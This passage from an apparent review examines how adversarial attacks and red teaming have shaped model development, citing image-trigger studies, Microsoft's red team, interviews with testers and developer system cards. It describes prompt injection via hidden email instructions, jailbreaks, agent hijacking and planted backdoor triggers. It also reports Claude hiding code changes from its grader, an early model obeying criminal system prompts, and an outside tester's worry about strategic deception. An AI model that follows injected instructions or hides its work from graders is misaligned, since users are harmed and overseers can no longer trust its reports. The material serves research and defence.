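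An engineer could learn more from the same attack by sorting the pictures by distance and looking at the most fragile ones. If most of them were dark, the engineer might suspect that the training data contained too few violent scenes at night, and could check. Bhatt and colleagues describe engineers who saw an average, and do not mention anyone looking at individual pictures. The company clearly used the attack to rank models. The ranking may well have influenced which model the company released, but the study reports neither such a decision nor a fault that someone diagnosed and fixed.

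The team noticed that its more robust models had more convincing saliency maps, which highlighted the relevant parts of the picture. Bhatt and colleagues note that this agrees with other research from the time. One proposed reason is that the smallest successful attack exploits fragile features, so a model that resists it has to rely on sturdier ones, which people are more likely to recognise. That is plausible, but the team judged for itself how convincing the maps were.

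Many of the organisations in the study also used adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives a mathematical justification for this. If a model's error changes smoothly, a training step on the most damaging version of an input also reduces the error in that worst case. Adversarial training can therefore make a model more robust without anyone diagnosing what was wrong with it, which may be good enough for a team that only wants a more robust filter.

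### Changing a post word by word

The second organisation ran forums and used a model that labelled posts as positive or negative. Its quality-assurance team wanted to know the smallest edit that would flip a post's label. The team was particularly interested in posts the model mislabelled, such as a negative post labelled positive, and in which edits would lead the model to label them correctly.

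A word has no brightness to turn up or down, but language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Engineers can therefore calculate how the model's confidence would respond to a slight change in those numbers:

importance of a word = change in confidence ÷ small change in the word's embedding

The team ranked the words of a post by this gradient, altered the most important ones and reran the model until the label flipped. They counted how many important words had to change and measured the straight-line distance between the embeddings of the original and edited posts.

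Suppose the model labels the post "Great, my parcel is lost again" as positive, and "Great" is at the top of the ranking. An engineer replaces "Great" with "So", and the label changes to negative. The engineer now knows which word the mistake depended on, and would learn less from a list of altered pixels.

The model may have made this error because it fails to recognise sarcasm, or because it treats "great" as praise wherever it appears. Testing it on two more posts would help to show which. "Lovely, lost again" is sarcastic but doesn't contain "great", while "There was a great deal of damage" contains it without sarcasm. If the model gets only the first one wrong, sarcasm is the more likely problem, and the team could collect more sarcastic posts for training.

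The ranking is only a guide, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and replacing a word is a large change. Choosing different words might therefore flip the label with fewer edits.

The earlier table of deployed explanations lists this case as feature attribution. The engineers used the explanation to decide where to attack. The text team had a better chance of finding a fault than the image team, because its results were words that anyone could read. Bhatt and colleagues do not say whether the text team found one, or whether it changed the model or its data afterwards.

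### Attacks that a person can describe

Feature-level attacks change a picture by adding something a person can describe, rather than by slightly altering thousands of pixels. They are meant to make image attacks as easy to understand as edited words. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) created these attacks with an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture.

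Their method adjusts the numbers inside the generator, whereas the usual attack adjusts pixels. The generator produces a small patch, and a program pastes it into many different pictures at random positions. The program then changes the generator's numbers to make the classifier more confident in a chosen wrong label, and repeats the process. One penalty discourages grainy patterns, and others can discourage patches that look like the object the wrong label names, because developers learn little when a classifier labels a picture of a fly as a fly.

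One set of patches made a classifier mistake bees for flies. The patches contained coloured circles, so the researchers guessed that the classifier associated pictures of a bee next to coloured balls with flies. The patches might instead have worked through a pattern that people can't see, so the researchers tested their guess by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier was 55% confident that the original picture showed a bee and 97% confident that the new one showed a fly.

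This check makes the method useful for diagnosis, because the researchers predicted a failure from the attack and then produced it without the attack. But they selected their examples, trying up to ten natural objects for most attacks and displaying the six of 50 test pictures where the object had the strongest effect. The experiment shows that such failures exist and that people can discover them, but not how often they occur in ordinary photographs.

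Other patches pointed to a more serious fault. The patches generated for the label "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, which the researchers describe as a socially harmful bias.

The researchers also tried to correct the classifier by training it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary pictures from five pairs of similar categories, such as lions and tigers. Its accuracy on such mixtures rose by 42 percentage points on average, and by 60 points for patches. Each test used the same kind of attack as the training, and the researchers do not report whether the training also prevented mistakes with real objects like the traffic light.

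A person still had to look at the patches and think of an object to paste. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step. Their program, SNAFUE, generates patches and then searches a large collection of photographs for ones that the classifier represents similarly. It found hundreds of weaknesses that people could easily describe.

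Some of the weaknesses suggest what might be causing them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, report that pasting a young child into a picture of a tandem made the classifier label it a tricycle. They attribute this to biased training data; perhaps the training pictures of tricycles often included children. They attribute other mistakes, such as confusing red and orange cars with fiddler crabs, to how the classifier represents images. Training on more pictures of children on tandems might correct the first mistake but would not correct the second.

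SNAFUE worked best on categories that already resembled each other. When the researchers tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for vehicles and other traffic objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the pictures. They chose these categories because a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian is dangerous. The result is mildly reassuring about the classifier, but it may also reflect the limits of the search.

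### Can people identify a planted trigger?

In the experiments so far, the researchers interpreted their own attacks. For the 2023 study, Casper and colleagues planted known faults in a classifier and tested whether other people could identify them from the images that various methods produced. Each fault was a trigger that made the classifier give a particular wrong label. There were 12, four of each type:

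| Type of trigger | Example | Resulting label | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji stuck on the picture | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style | The picture redrawn in the style of a jaguar | Vizsla, a breed of dog | 98.1% |
| Natural object | A fork somewhere in the picture | Cicada | 30.8% |

The researchers altered one training picture in 3,000 to plant a patch or style trigger. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have given little sign of trouble.

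The researchers first gave 16 feature-attribution methods pictures that contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to highlight the trigger better than a simple edge detector. The main experiment used nine methods that create or assemble images meant to reveal the trigger, without a picture that contains it. Seven came from earlier work and two were new, including a version of SNAFUE.

For each trigger, people saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options. A hundred people judged each method, and another hundred saw the images from all nine methods together. Someone guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

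No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The best individual methods were SNAFUE and the two that used feature-level patches. Combining all nine did slightly better than any one alone, but the difference could be chance. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, put the best earlier result at 49%. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If a share p of the people recognised the trigger and everyone else guessed, then:

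p + (1 − p) ÷ 8 = 0.49, so p ≈ 0.42

On that assumption, about four in ten people learned the answer from the images. None of the methods worked for the style triggers, perhaps because a texture spread over a whole picture is hard to recognise in isolation.

The task was also easier than real debugging. Casper and colleagues point out that classifiers tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly. Participants chose from eight options, one of which was correct, and the researchers already knew which wrong label to investigate. A developer who suspected nothing would have to examine all 1,000 of this classifier's labels, or 10,000 images at ten per label.

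The 2024 competition invited other researchers to do better on the same classifier. One team set a new record by improving a method that trains an image generator to produce patches. The organisers also asked entrants to find four secret triggers, all natural objects, using any method. One trigger, a spoon, made the classifier label an image as a lawn mower. Of five entries, two found all four triggers, two found three and one found a single trigger.

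This is the strongest evidence that attacks can reveal a fault to someone who doesn't know it in advance, although only one of the two perfect entries relied on attacks. The other tested how strongly the classifier responded to a long list of words. Both also compared the faulty classifier with a clean one. A developer who has adapted a public model can compare it with the original, but this won't reveal a fault that both models share. Like the earlier participants, entrants also knew there were exactly four triggers and which labels they affected.

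Neither study's task included repair. Casper and colleagues left applying these methods to real-world systems for future work, and none of the studies of feature-level attacks described here documents a company using such an attack on its own product.

### Tricks that real users had tried

*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) is the closest example from a company. The team worked at Google, and some of them were responsible for the safety of its advertisements. They had seen people disguise forbidden pictures to get them past Google's filters, and they built a public test from similar tricks. It includes 22 kinds of disguise, such as covering a picture with icons or coloured patterns, or blending it into another picture. People could still recognise what nearly all the disguised pictures showed.

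The researchers trained classifiers on 19 of the disguises and kept three for testing. The classifiers became very accurate on the disguises they had trained on but improved much less on the other three. In the terms used earlier, the training removed many failures without fully removing the bug. A team that retrains its model on known attacks may therefore still be unprepared for new ones.

The study shows that Google engineers turned real attacks into a systematic test and learned which disguises defeated which models. It used pictures of everyday objects, such as dogs and birds, and does not report any change to Google's own filters.

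In the same paper, adversarial training with tiny pixel changes, the kind that projected gradient descent finds, made classifiers worse at recognising disguised pictures. A team that ranks its models by average distance, as the moderation company did, and chooses the one with the largest could therefore end up with a model that is easier to fool with a few icons.

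## Has red teaming changed how language models are developed?

Red teaming has changed how some of the largest developers build and release language models. Their own documents describe findings that led them to retrain a model, add filters or change their rules for testing. There is less evidence from other organisations, where some testers describe findings that their managers did not want.

A red teamer usually attacks a language model by writing to it. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, give the example of an assistant that summarises a person's emails. A scammer sends that person a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and shows the person a malicious link. This attack, called a prompt injection, works because language models often fail to separate the instructions they should follow from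 the text they are only meant to read. Another attack, called a jailbreak, uses one or more messages to get a model to ignore its safety training.

### Who does the red teaming?

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and between 2021 and October 2024 the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, describe the company's experience in their paper. The paper is good evidence of how one well-funded team works, but it does not report how many findings led to a repair.

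The team imitates ordinary users as well as attackers, since a product can do harm without anyone trying to break it. The paper describes five cases:

| Product | Role the testers played | Problem | Repair reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads text and pictures | Malicious user | Often obeyed harmful instructions in a picture after refusing them as text | None |
| Language model linked to speech software | Scammer | Agreed to talk people into a scam | None |
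| Chatbot | Person in distress | Might respond badly to grief or thoughts of self-harm | None |
| Image generator | Ordinary user | Might show gender stereotypes when asked for a boss and a secretary | None |
| Video-processing service | Malicious user | An outdated component gave access to internal systems | Component updated and isolated |

The only repair listed in the table was to ordinary software. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for dealing with them, so they may have fixed the other problems too.

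Microsoft's testers use their own free software, PyRIT, to write variations of a message, send them and score the replies. They found automatic scoring good enough for simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but relied on specialists to judge replies about medicine or weapons.

Other teams have far fewer resources. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Some tested their own company's products, some worked for outside testing firms, and others were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience. One participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns. On a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system.

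Nobody knows how many organisations red-team. The 33% figure in ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* comes from a 2025 survey by Applause, which sells software testing and benefits if other companies think they test too little. The article omits the number of respondents. Earlier surveys of machine learning security reported no comparable figure.

### How does a bad reply become a finding?

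Microsoft's team describes an attack by naming the system, the kind of person the testers imitated, the steps that reproduce the failure, the weakness that allows it and the harm that could follow. A product team can then repeat the attack and judge how urgently the weakness needs fixing.

A language model may give a different reply each time it receives the same message, so testers have to repeat their attempts. To check the image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's testers sent each description 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate:

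attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

This rate can make a weakness look smaller than it is to someone persistent. If an attack works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works is:

1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.79

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied how people decide what counts as a success in red teaming. They interviewed 22 people who work with adversarial datasets, which are collections of messages designed to make a model misbehave. Twelve had created their own dataset and ten had reused existing ones. The researchers found the interviewees through public datasets and papers. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is much better evidence of how people make these tests than of what companies do with the results.

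People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. One participant focused on requests for illegal advice because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another removed 100 copyright-related requests from a well-known collection because he disagreed with their labels. A third found that a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words.

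Even when a request is obviously dangerous, the response can be hard to grade. A model asked how to build a bomb may give fictional instructions that could not work. Some testers would count this as a failure because the model did not refuse, while others would not because the answer is useless. One participant observed that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem". A foreign researcher was also unsure whether requests about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law where he worked differed from the law at home.

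Participants mostly used software for grading. One had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, too many for people to read. Another combined three automatic graders, one of which just looked for harmful words and often made mistakes.

Nineteen of the 22 participants tested models with single messages. This misses failures that build up over a conversation, as when a person hides the purpose of a request and works toward it over several messages. None of the participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

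Testers can also misjudge how serious a flaw is when they grade it separately from others. In 2025 a US government centre, CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and acts for its user. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers first considered the flaws found in it "useless" because existing safeguards seemed to block them. Researchers then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and could take over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

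Outsiders often cannot tell how a developer got its red-teaming results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 on manual testing and 190 on automated testing. Some published the full instructions given to the testers or the attacking program, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

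### When nobody wants the finding

A red team that only reports problems depends on others to solve them. Ren and colleagues identify three ways organisations weaken this process, which they call resistance, inertia and "mediocracy".

Resistance means that an organisation refuses to make a change that a finding shows is needed. In one case, testers broke into a weather prediction system, paused the sensors that supplied its data and generated reports of disasters that had not happened. They had made the reports entertaining, and managers at first thought they might be useful for promotion on social media. Later the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the engineers defending it could not fix it. Another participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win, because this would "avoid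 a lot of potential trouble later on".

Timing helps explain this. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding at that stage can delay the product and force the company to redo expensive work. Acting on the same finding during design would cost less because there is less to rebuild.

Inertia occurs when a red team finds few faults because of its own methods, even though the system may be unsafe. Testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the faults those colleagues already expect. A manager told one team to use its imagination and avoid attacks described online, assuming that engineers had already fixed those, and nobody checked whether they had.

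The researchers use "mediocracy" to mean doing just enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at an online shopping company said it would aim to be "the second least" compliant firm in its industry. She thought safer products would be less pleasant to use and that regulators were unlikely to single the company out. Elsewhere, a tester received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. He wrote messages to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. Even a thorough test of this kind can miss harms that are not on the list.

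Experienced testers may be scarce partly because of the working conditions described in the interviews. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who looked at disturbing material all day. At one company, men who objected to reviewing pornographic output moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women.

These accounts come only from a small group of testers. Keyword lists may be more common in China, where the state closely regulates online speech. The problem with late testing is less likely to be specific to China, since redesigning a finished product is expensive anywhere.

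### What do the rules require?

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks. The Act does not require them to find the bug behind a failure, so a filter may be enough if it reduces the risk.

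In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Regulation has encouraged some people to test models. For example, one participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues designed tests to check whether models met the EU's requirements. But a requirement to red-team may demand little if red teaming is loosely defined. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed cases from industry and the research literature and found that basic questions about what the term means were still open. It accepts that the practice may be valuable, but argues that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", or measures that look reassuring without making anyone much safer.

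### Findings that changed a model before release

The best-documented changes appear in system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic traces two failures to the training data.

The first failure involved system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 often followed these instructions even when they involved helping with serious crimes. In one test, the instructions were to run a medical advice app that sold sham products, and the early versions complied almost every time.

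While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples. This was the only set for that stage of training that contained harmful system prompts. Anthropic did not think the omission was the whole cause, and it also made several other changes to the training. In the medical test, the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models had.

The second failure involved an experiment Anthropic had previously published, in which a model read that it belonged to a company with ties to a fictional chicken producer, Jones Foods. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods as if the story were true. Anthropic believes Claude learned the story from about 150,000 published transcripts of the experiment, which were in its training data without the instructions that set up the fiction.

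Anthropic treated the behaviour with further training instead of removing the transcripts that caused it and starting again. It trained the model to answer messages from the experiment as an older model would, one that the transcripts had not influenced. This mostly stopped the behaviour. To prevent the problem in later models, the company also began to put a marker in the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can keep them out of training data.

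Some weaknesses remained after testing found them. In one kind of jailbreak, an attacker shows the model a long conversation in which an assistant appears to misbehave, then makes a harmful request. Claude Opus 4 complied with about 25% of such requests in one test, nearly the same share as earlier models. Anthropic argued that its protections against the most serious dangers did not depend on the model's own behaviour.

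These are the developer's own accounts, and nobody can check the explanations without the training data. Fortune (2025) reported that an outside tester, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version because of its capacity for strategic deception, but Fortune took this from Anthropic's report, so it is not independent confirmation. Anthropic's account is still more believable than a list of successes would be, because the company disclosed an embarrassing mistake and an outsider's objection.

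Anthropic later described a more modest role for test results in training. In an appendix to its pilot report on sabotage risk, from summer 2025, it said that results from its alignment tests, which look for unwanted aims and behaviour, had mostly affected broad decisions, such as how much training against harmful behaviour to use and how strongly to emphasise system prompts. The company also tried using the testing tools to create a few dozen training exercises, but these made no appreciable difference, even to the narrow behaviours they targeted. Correcting a problem in a large model may therefore take far more examples than revealing it does.

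According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's engineers wrote fixes in response to red teaming before the company released ChatGPT Agent. Sixteen researchers with doctorates relevant to biological safety submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. This account links testing to response more clearly than most interviews do, because it includes the number of attempts and a threshold for acting on them. It doesn't show how well the fixes would work against attacks the researchers hadn't tried.

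### Filters, new tests and changes of policy

Developers use some tests to choose a model's safeguards rather than to change the model itself. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes how the company runs tests before release and then chooses among fixed sets of safeguards. Anthropic (2026) treats its newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it releases them with automated filters that try to detect and block such requests. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on biology and has broader restrictions, which also limit some research that could be used for good or harm.

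Here the test directly affects what the company releases, although it hasn't revealed a bug. Knowledge that could help someone make a weapon may also help a student or a doctor, so blocking certain uses can make more sense than trying to correct the model.

For prompt injection, the models themselves have become harder to attack. On a benchmark created by a security company and two government institutes, the chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was:

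| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.0% |

Anthropic tested these models without the extra protections in its products, so those protections can't account for the improvement. Haiku 5.5 was still weak when it operated a computer through the screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time. In a separate test on coding tasks, an automated attacker succeeded in 58% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 and less than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. That attacker had learned by attacking earlier Claude models, so it may be worse at finding new weaknesses.

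OpenAI also uses an automated red team to attack the agent in its web browser, as *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes. The attacking program learns by reinforcement learning, which gives more successful attempts a higher reward. OpenAI patches the weaknesses this program finds, ideally before criminals find them. Red teaming therefore continues after release, as part of maintaining the product.

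Developers can also turn a finding into a new test. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from the program that graded its work. The company then gave its models records of those sessions and asked them to summarise what they had done. The request did not mention the hidden changes, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 admitted to them 96.2% of the time. The test measures honesty about the behaviour, so a model could do well on it while still hiding changes from the grader.

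Testing has also changed policy. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act in unintended ways from very low to low, saying that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's response to incidents in outside testers' systems. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to commit to a set of safety practices, and it extended its monitoring to most of its own use of advanced agents. These measures make testing safer but do not correct whatever led a model to misbehave.

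### Do teams look for the cause or block the symptom?

Teams do both, but finding the cause is harder with a language model than with ordinary software. The video service in Microsoft's account had an outdated component, which an engineer could identify and replace. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when a message produces a harmful reply from a language model, testers have "little insight" into why, or into which other messages would have the same effect.

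Microsoft used a repeated cycle of red teaming and repair for its Phi-3 models. Testers look for failures, developers try to fix them, and testers then check for remaining problems and new ones caused by the fixes. Like adversarial training, this cycle can make a model safer without anyone learning why it failed, and the model may still be unprepared for new attacks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues doubt that developers can remove every failure. They cite a theoretical result that for any output a model has some chance of producing, there is a long enough prompt that will elicit it. They aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Suppose a scammer can earn €200 from an attack that costs €50 in labor. If repeated testing and repair raise that cost to €500, the attack would lose money, even though it would still work.

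Blocking symptoms makes attacks more expensive, which is a good reason to do it when the attacker wants money. It is less helpful for ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident. If a chatbot gives bad advice to people who mention suicide, making attacks more expensive does not protect them.

A weakness may also be hard to separate from an ability that users want. Larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which made them more useful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak. Simply training them to follow instructions less would make them less useful. Restoring the missing training examples at Anthropic had no such obvious drawback.

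A team's options also depend on whether it owns the model. Anthropic could search its own training data for references to Jones Foods. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model is in the same position as the banks that buy models from suppliers. It usually can't search the training data, so it may have to rely on filters and clearer instructions.

### Is red teaming too focused on the model?

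In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the people, organisations and other software around them. They think red teaming should question the whole project. It should start when somebody proposes to use AI, by asking whether AI is needed and whom the system might harm, and continue until the system is retired. A team that tests only the finished model is too late to change the plan by asking these questions.

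They also want organisations to track each finding, decide how urgent it is, fix it if necessary and check that the fix has not caused another problem. Without this, they write, red teaming is only a performance. They do not expect an organisation to deal with every risk that testers raise.

Microsoft had already answered part of this criticism in an earlier paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which Majumdar and colleagues cite. Microsoft's team agrees that testing the model alone is not enough, and it often attacks complete products. In one operation, it extracted users' private data by combining several prompt injections with the product's ability to run code, an attack that a test of the model alone would probably have missed. The criticism therefore applies much better to the academic testers who send single messages to a model.

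Accounts of red teaming still differ on when it should begin. Microsoft describes attacks on existing products, while Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to challenge the decision to build a product at all. The weather system supports Majumdar and colleagues' case, because testers found a fault in its design when nobody was willing to redesign it. But a red team that questions every decision would take over much of the work of managers, lawyers and product designers. It would also make red teaming, which Feffer and colleagues already describe as a "big-tent idea", even harder to define.

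Testing a model separately from the products that use it is also practical, because one model may be used in thousands of products, and all of them can benefit if its developer fixes a weakness. Testing a particular product is the better way to find failures that depend on its users, its data and the tools it can reach. A company that builds both models and products therefore has good reason to test both.

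### Where did the practice come from?

Organised red teaming comes from the military and computer security. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. During the Cold War, red teams played the Soviet Union in American simulations. By the 1980s, the US National Security Agency was using such teams to test the security of classified systems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) presents AI red teaming as a specialised form of this security work.

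Microsoft's history fits that account but also includes research on adversarial examples. Microsoft built its AI red team out of its existing red teams. At first the team looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks on older kinds of machine learning model, then moved towards harmful content as language models spread.

Red teaming also draws on content moderation. One participant told Ren and colleagues that red teaming was like moderating the internet, except that it happened in advance. The lists of forbidden terms are a familiar moderation tool. Two of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed approached red teaming as detecting unsuitable content, and one of them had started from research on hate speech.

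The other 20 saw it as a search through an enormous number of possible messages for the ones that make a model fail. This is similar to looking for adversarial examples, and some of the methods overlap. One of the university researchers in China used mathematical optimisation to generate attacks on models whose inner workings he could access. Participants in the 2026 study more often connected the search to reinforcement learning, where a program also explores many possibilities to find the few that succeed.

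Microsoft's testers found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks need a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products do not provide. Handwritten jailbreaks also spread much more widely online than the strings of text that gradient methods produce. Adversarial-example research contributed to automated red teaming, but red teaming took its teams and procedures from security, and testers can do much of the work by writing prompts by hand.

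## How much can interviews and surveys show about a change in practice?

Interviews and surveys can show that some practitioners follow a practice, and often why. They are much weaker evidence that the practice has changed, because researchers usually question each group of people only once. In their 2026 review of research on responsible AI in industry, Deng and colleagues counted the methods used in 161 studies:

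| Method | Studies | What it can show about change |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | How people remember practice changing, and what they think caused it |
| Surveys | 28 | How common an answer is at one date, or at two if researchers repeat the questions |
| Workshops | 26 | How people react to a new tool or idea during the session |
| Contextual inquiry | 3 | What people do while a researcher watches, and what differs on a second visit |
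| Controlled experiments | 2 | Whether a tool makes a difference under test conditions |

The counts add up to more than 161 because some studies combined methods. Interview studies averaged 27 participants, workshops 12 and surveys 201.

Most evidence about change therefore depends on memory. An engineer who recalls that nobody tested for bias in 2019 may be right, or may be thinking of a previous employer or applying today's idea of what counts as a test.

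A review can compare older studies with newer ones, but the number of studies has grown too. Deng and colleagues found two papers from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Suppose that 1% of practitioners follow some practice and that this share never changes. The chance that at least one of them turns up among the participants is:

two studies of 27 people: 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%  
49 studies of 27 people: 1 − 0.99¹³²³ = more than 99.9%

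A reader would find more examples in the later studies even though nothing had changed. This can't explain everything in the review, since many participants in the early studies had never heard of the tools researchers showed them. But it is a reason to give more weight to how many people in a study follow a practice than to how many papers mention it.

### Different people can look like a change

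In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues' information on how organisations actually used explanations came mostly from members of the Partnership on AI, who probably use them more than other organisations do. Suppose that 60% of members and 20% of other organisations used explanations in 2020, and that both figures rose by ten percentage points by 2026. A researcher who interviewed members in 2020 and other organisations in 2026 would record a fall from 60% to 30%, although use had grown in both groups.

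Only one of the 21 people Mink and colleagues recruited on a freelancing website had tested a model against attacks before release. If a later study of employees found more testing, the difference might come from the type of job rather than a change in practice over time. Recruiting freelancers again would allow a fairer comparison, though it would still show little about employees.

The interviewer may also have a stake in the answers. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, led the interviews in which data scientists without such tools discussed whether explanations would help them. Nothing suggests that the company distorted their answers, but it is easy to agree that a product sounds useful, so these answers can't predict how many teams would later use one. Asking what a team did the last time a model failed would be more informative.

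### Different questions can look like a change

Balayn and colleagues asked practitioners about an imaginary room classifier, so their 2023 study can't show what those people do at work. But an imaginary task has an advantage for measuring change, because it can be reused, while real projects differ from year to year. Researchers could give the same classifier to similar practitioners in 2028 and see whether they notice more of its faults.

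Researchers repeating the study would also have to keep the interviewers' prompts the same. In the original study, three quarters of the more experienced practitioners discussed looking for hidden failures only when the interviewers prompted them. An interviewer who never prompted would have concluded that at most a quarter thought about such failures. Listing "security testing" as an option in a questionnaire is also a prompt. If an early study counts what people mention unprompted and a later one offers a list, the practice will appear to have spread. Researchers can avoid this by separately reporting the answers given before and after the prompt.

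### What can 21 people show?

None of Mink's 21 participants monitored their live models for attacks. To see how common such monitoring could still be, let p be the share of all practitioners who do it. If the researchers had chosen participants at random, the chance of finding nobody who does it would be (1 − p)²¹. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13

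Even a random sample in which no one monitored for attacks would be consistent with about 13% of practitioners doing so. One participant had tested before release, and the same method gives an upper bound of about 21% for that practice.

These bounds account only for random sampling error. None of the interview studies used a random sample, so the true share among all practitioners could be higher than the bounds suggest.

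Comparing two small studies is harder. Suppose a new study of 21 people found four who had tested their models against attacks, up from one in an earlier study of the same size. If practice had not changed, chance alone would divide these five people at least this unevenly between the two studies about a third of the time. The new study would have to find seven such people for that chance to fall below 5%. An increase from one person in 21 to one in three would be a very large change in practice, and studies of this size could easily miss anything smaller.

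### Going back to the same people

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by interviewing the same people again. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) reports 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, 26 practitioners took part both times, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

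Because the same people took part in both rounds, a difference in recruitment can't explain the shift they describe. But only 26 of the original 55 returned, and people who had left the field or lost interest in ethics may have been the least likely to come back. Those who returned had three more years of experience, and some may have moved to more senior jobs where ethics came up more often. ChatGPT was also released between the two rounds, which greatly increased public discussion of AI.

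Vaast studied how developers deal with moral ambivalence, where there are good arguments for opposite courses of action. The interviews are therefore evidence about attitudes rather than tool use, since a developer can take ethics more seriously without ever running SHAP or attacking a model.

### Asking the same questions again

Oldfield (2024), in *Technical challenges and perception*, repeated the fairness survey by Holstein and colleagues to find out what had improved between 2019 and 2022. The questions were the same, but the respondents were very different. The earlier survey had 267 respondents. Oldfield advertised to more than 2,000 people and approached over 100 directly, and 21 responded. Half of them worked at companies with fewer than 250 employees, whereas many in the earlier survey worked at very large businesses.

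Oldfield reports that a larger share of respondents prioritised fairness than in the earlier survey. In the new survey, 45% said they prioritised it, rather than prioritising it moderately, a little or not at all. Judging by the percentages, this was probably nine of the 20 people who answered the question. Even if the sample were random, that result would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 23% to 68%.

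Practice changed less than priorities did. In each survey, about 30% of respondents had key measures for monitoring fairness during development. Oldfield interprets the increased priority as a possible general move among practitioners, but concludes that very little had changed overall. Deng and colleagues fairly cite the first point as evidence of growing awareness, but the second matters more for understanding what teams do.

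Deng and colleagues also date the survey to 2024, the year of its journal issue, although the answers are from 2022 at the latest. Such delays are common; for example, Shankar and colleagues published their study of machine learning engineers in 2024 but conducted the interviews in 2021 and 2022. Because Deng and colleagues compare studies by publication date, some of the practice they describe as recent is older than those dates suggest.

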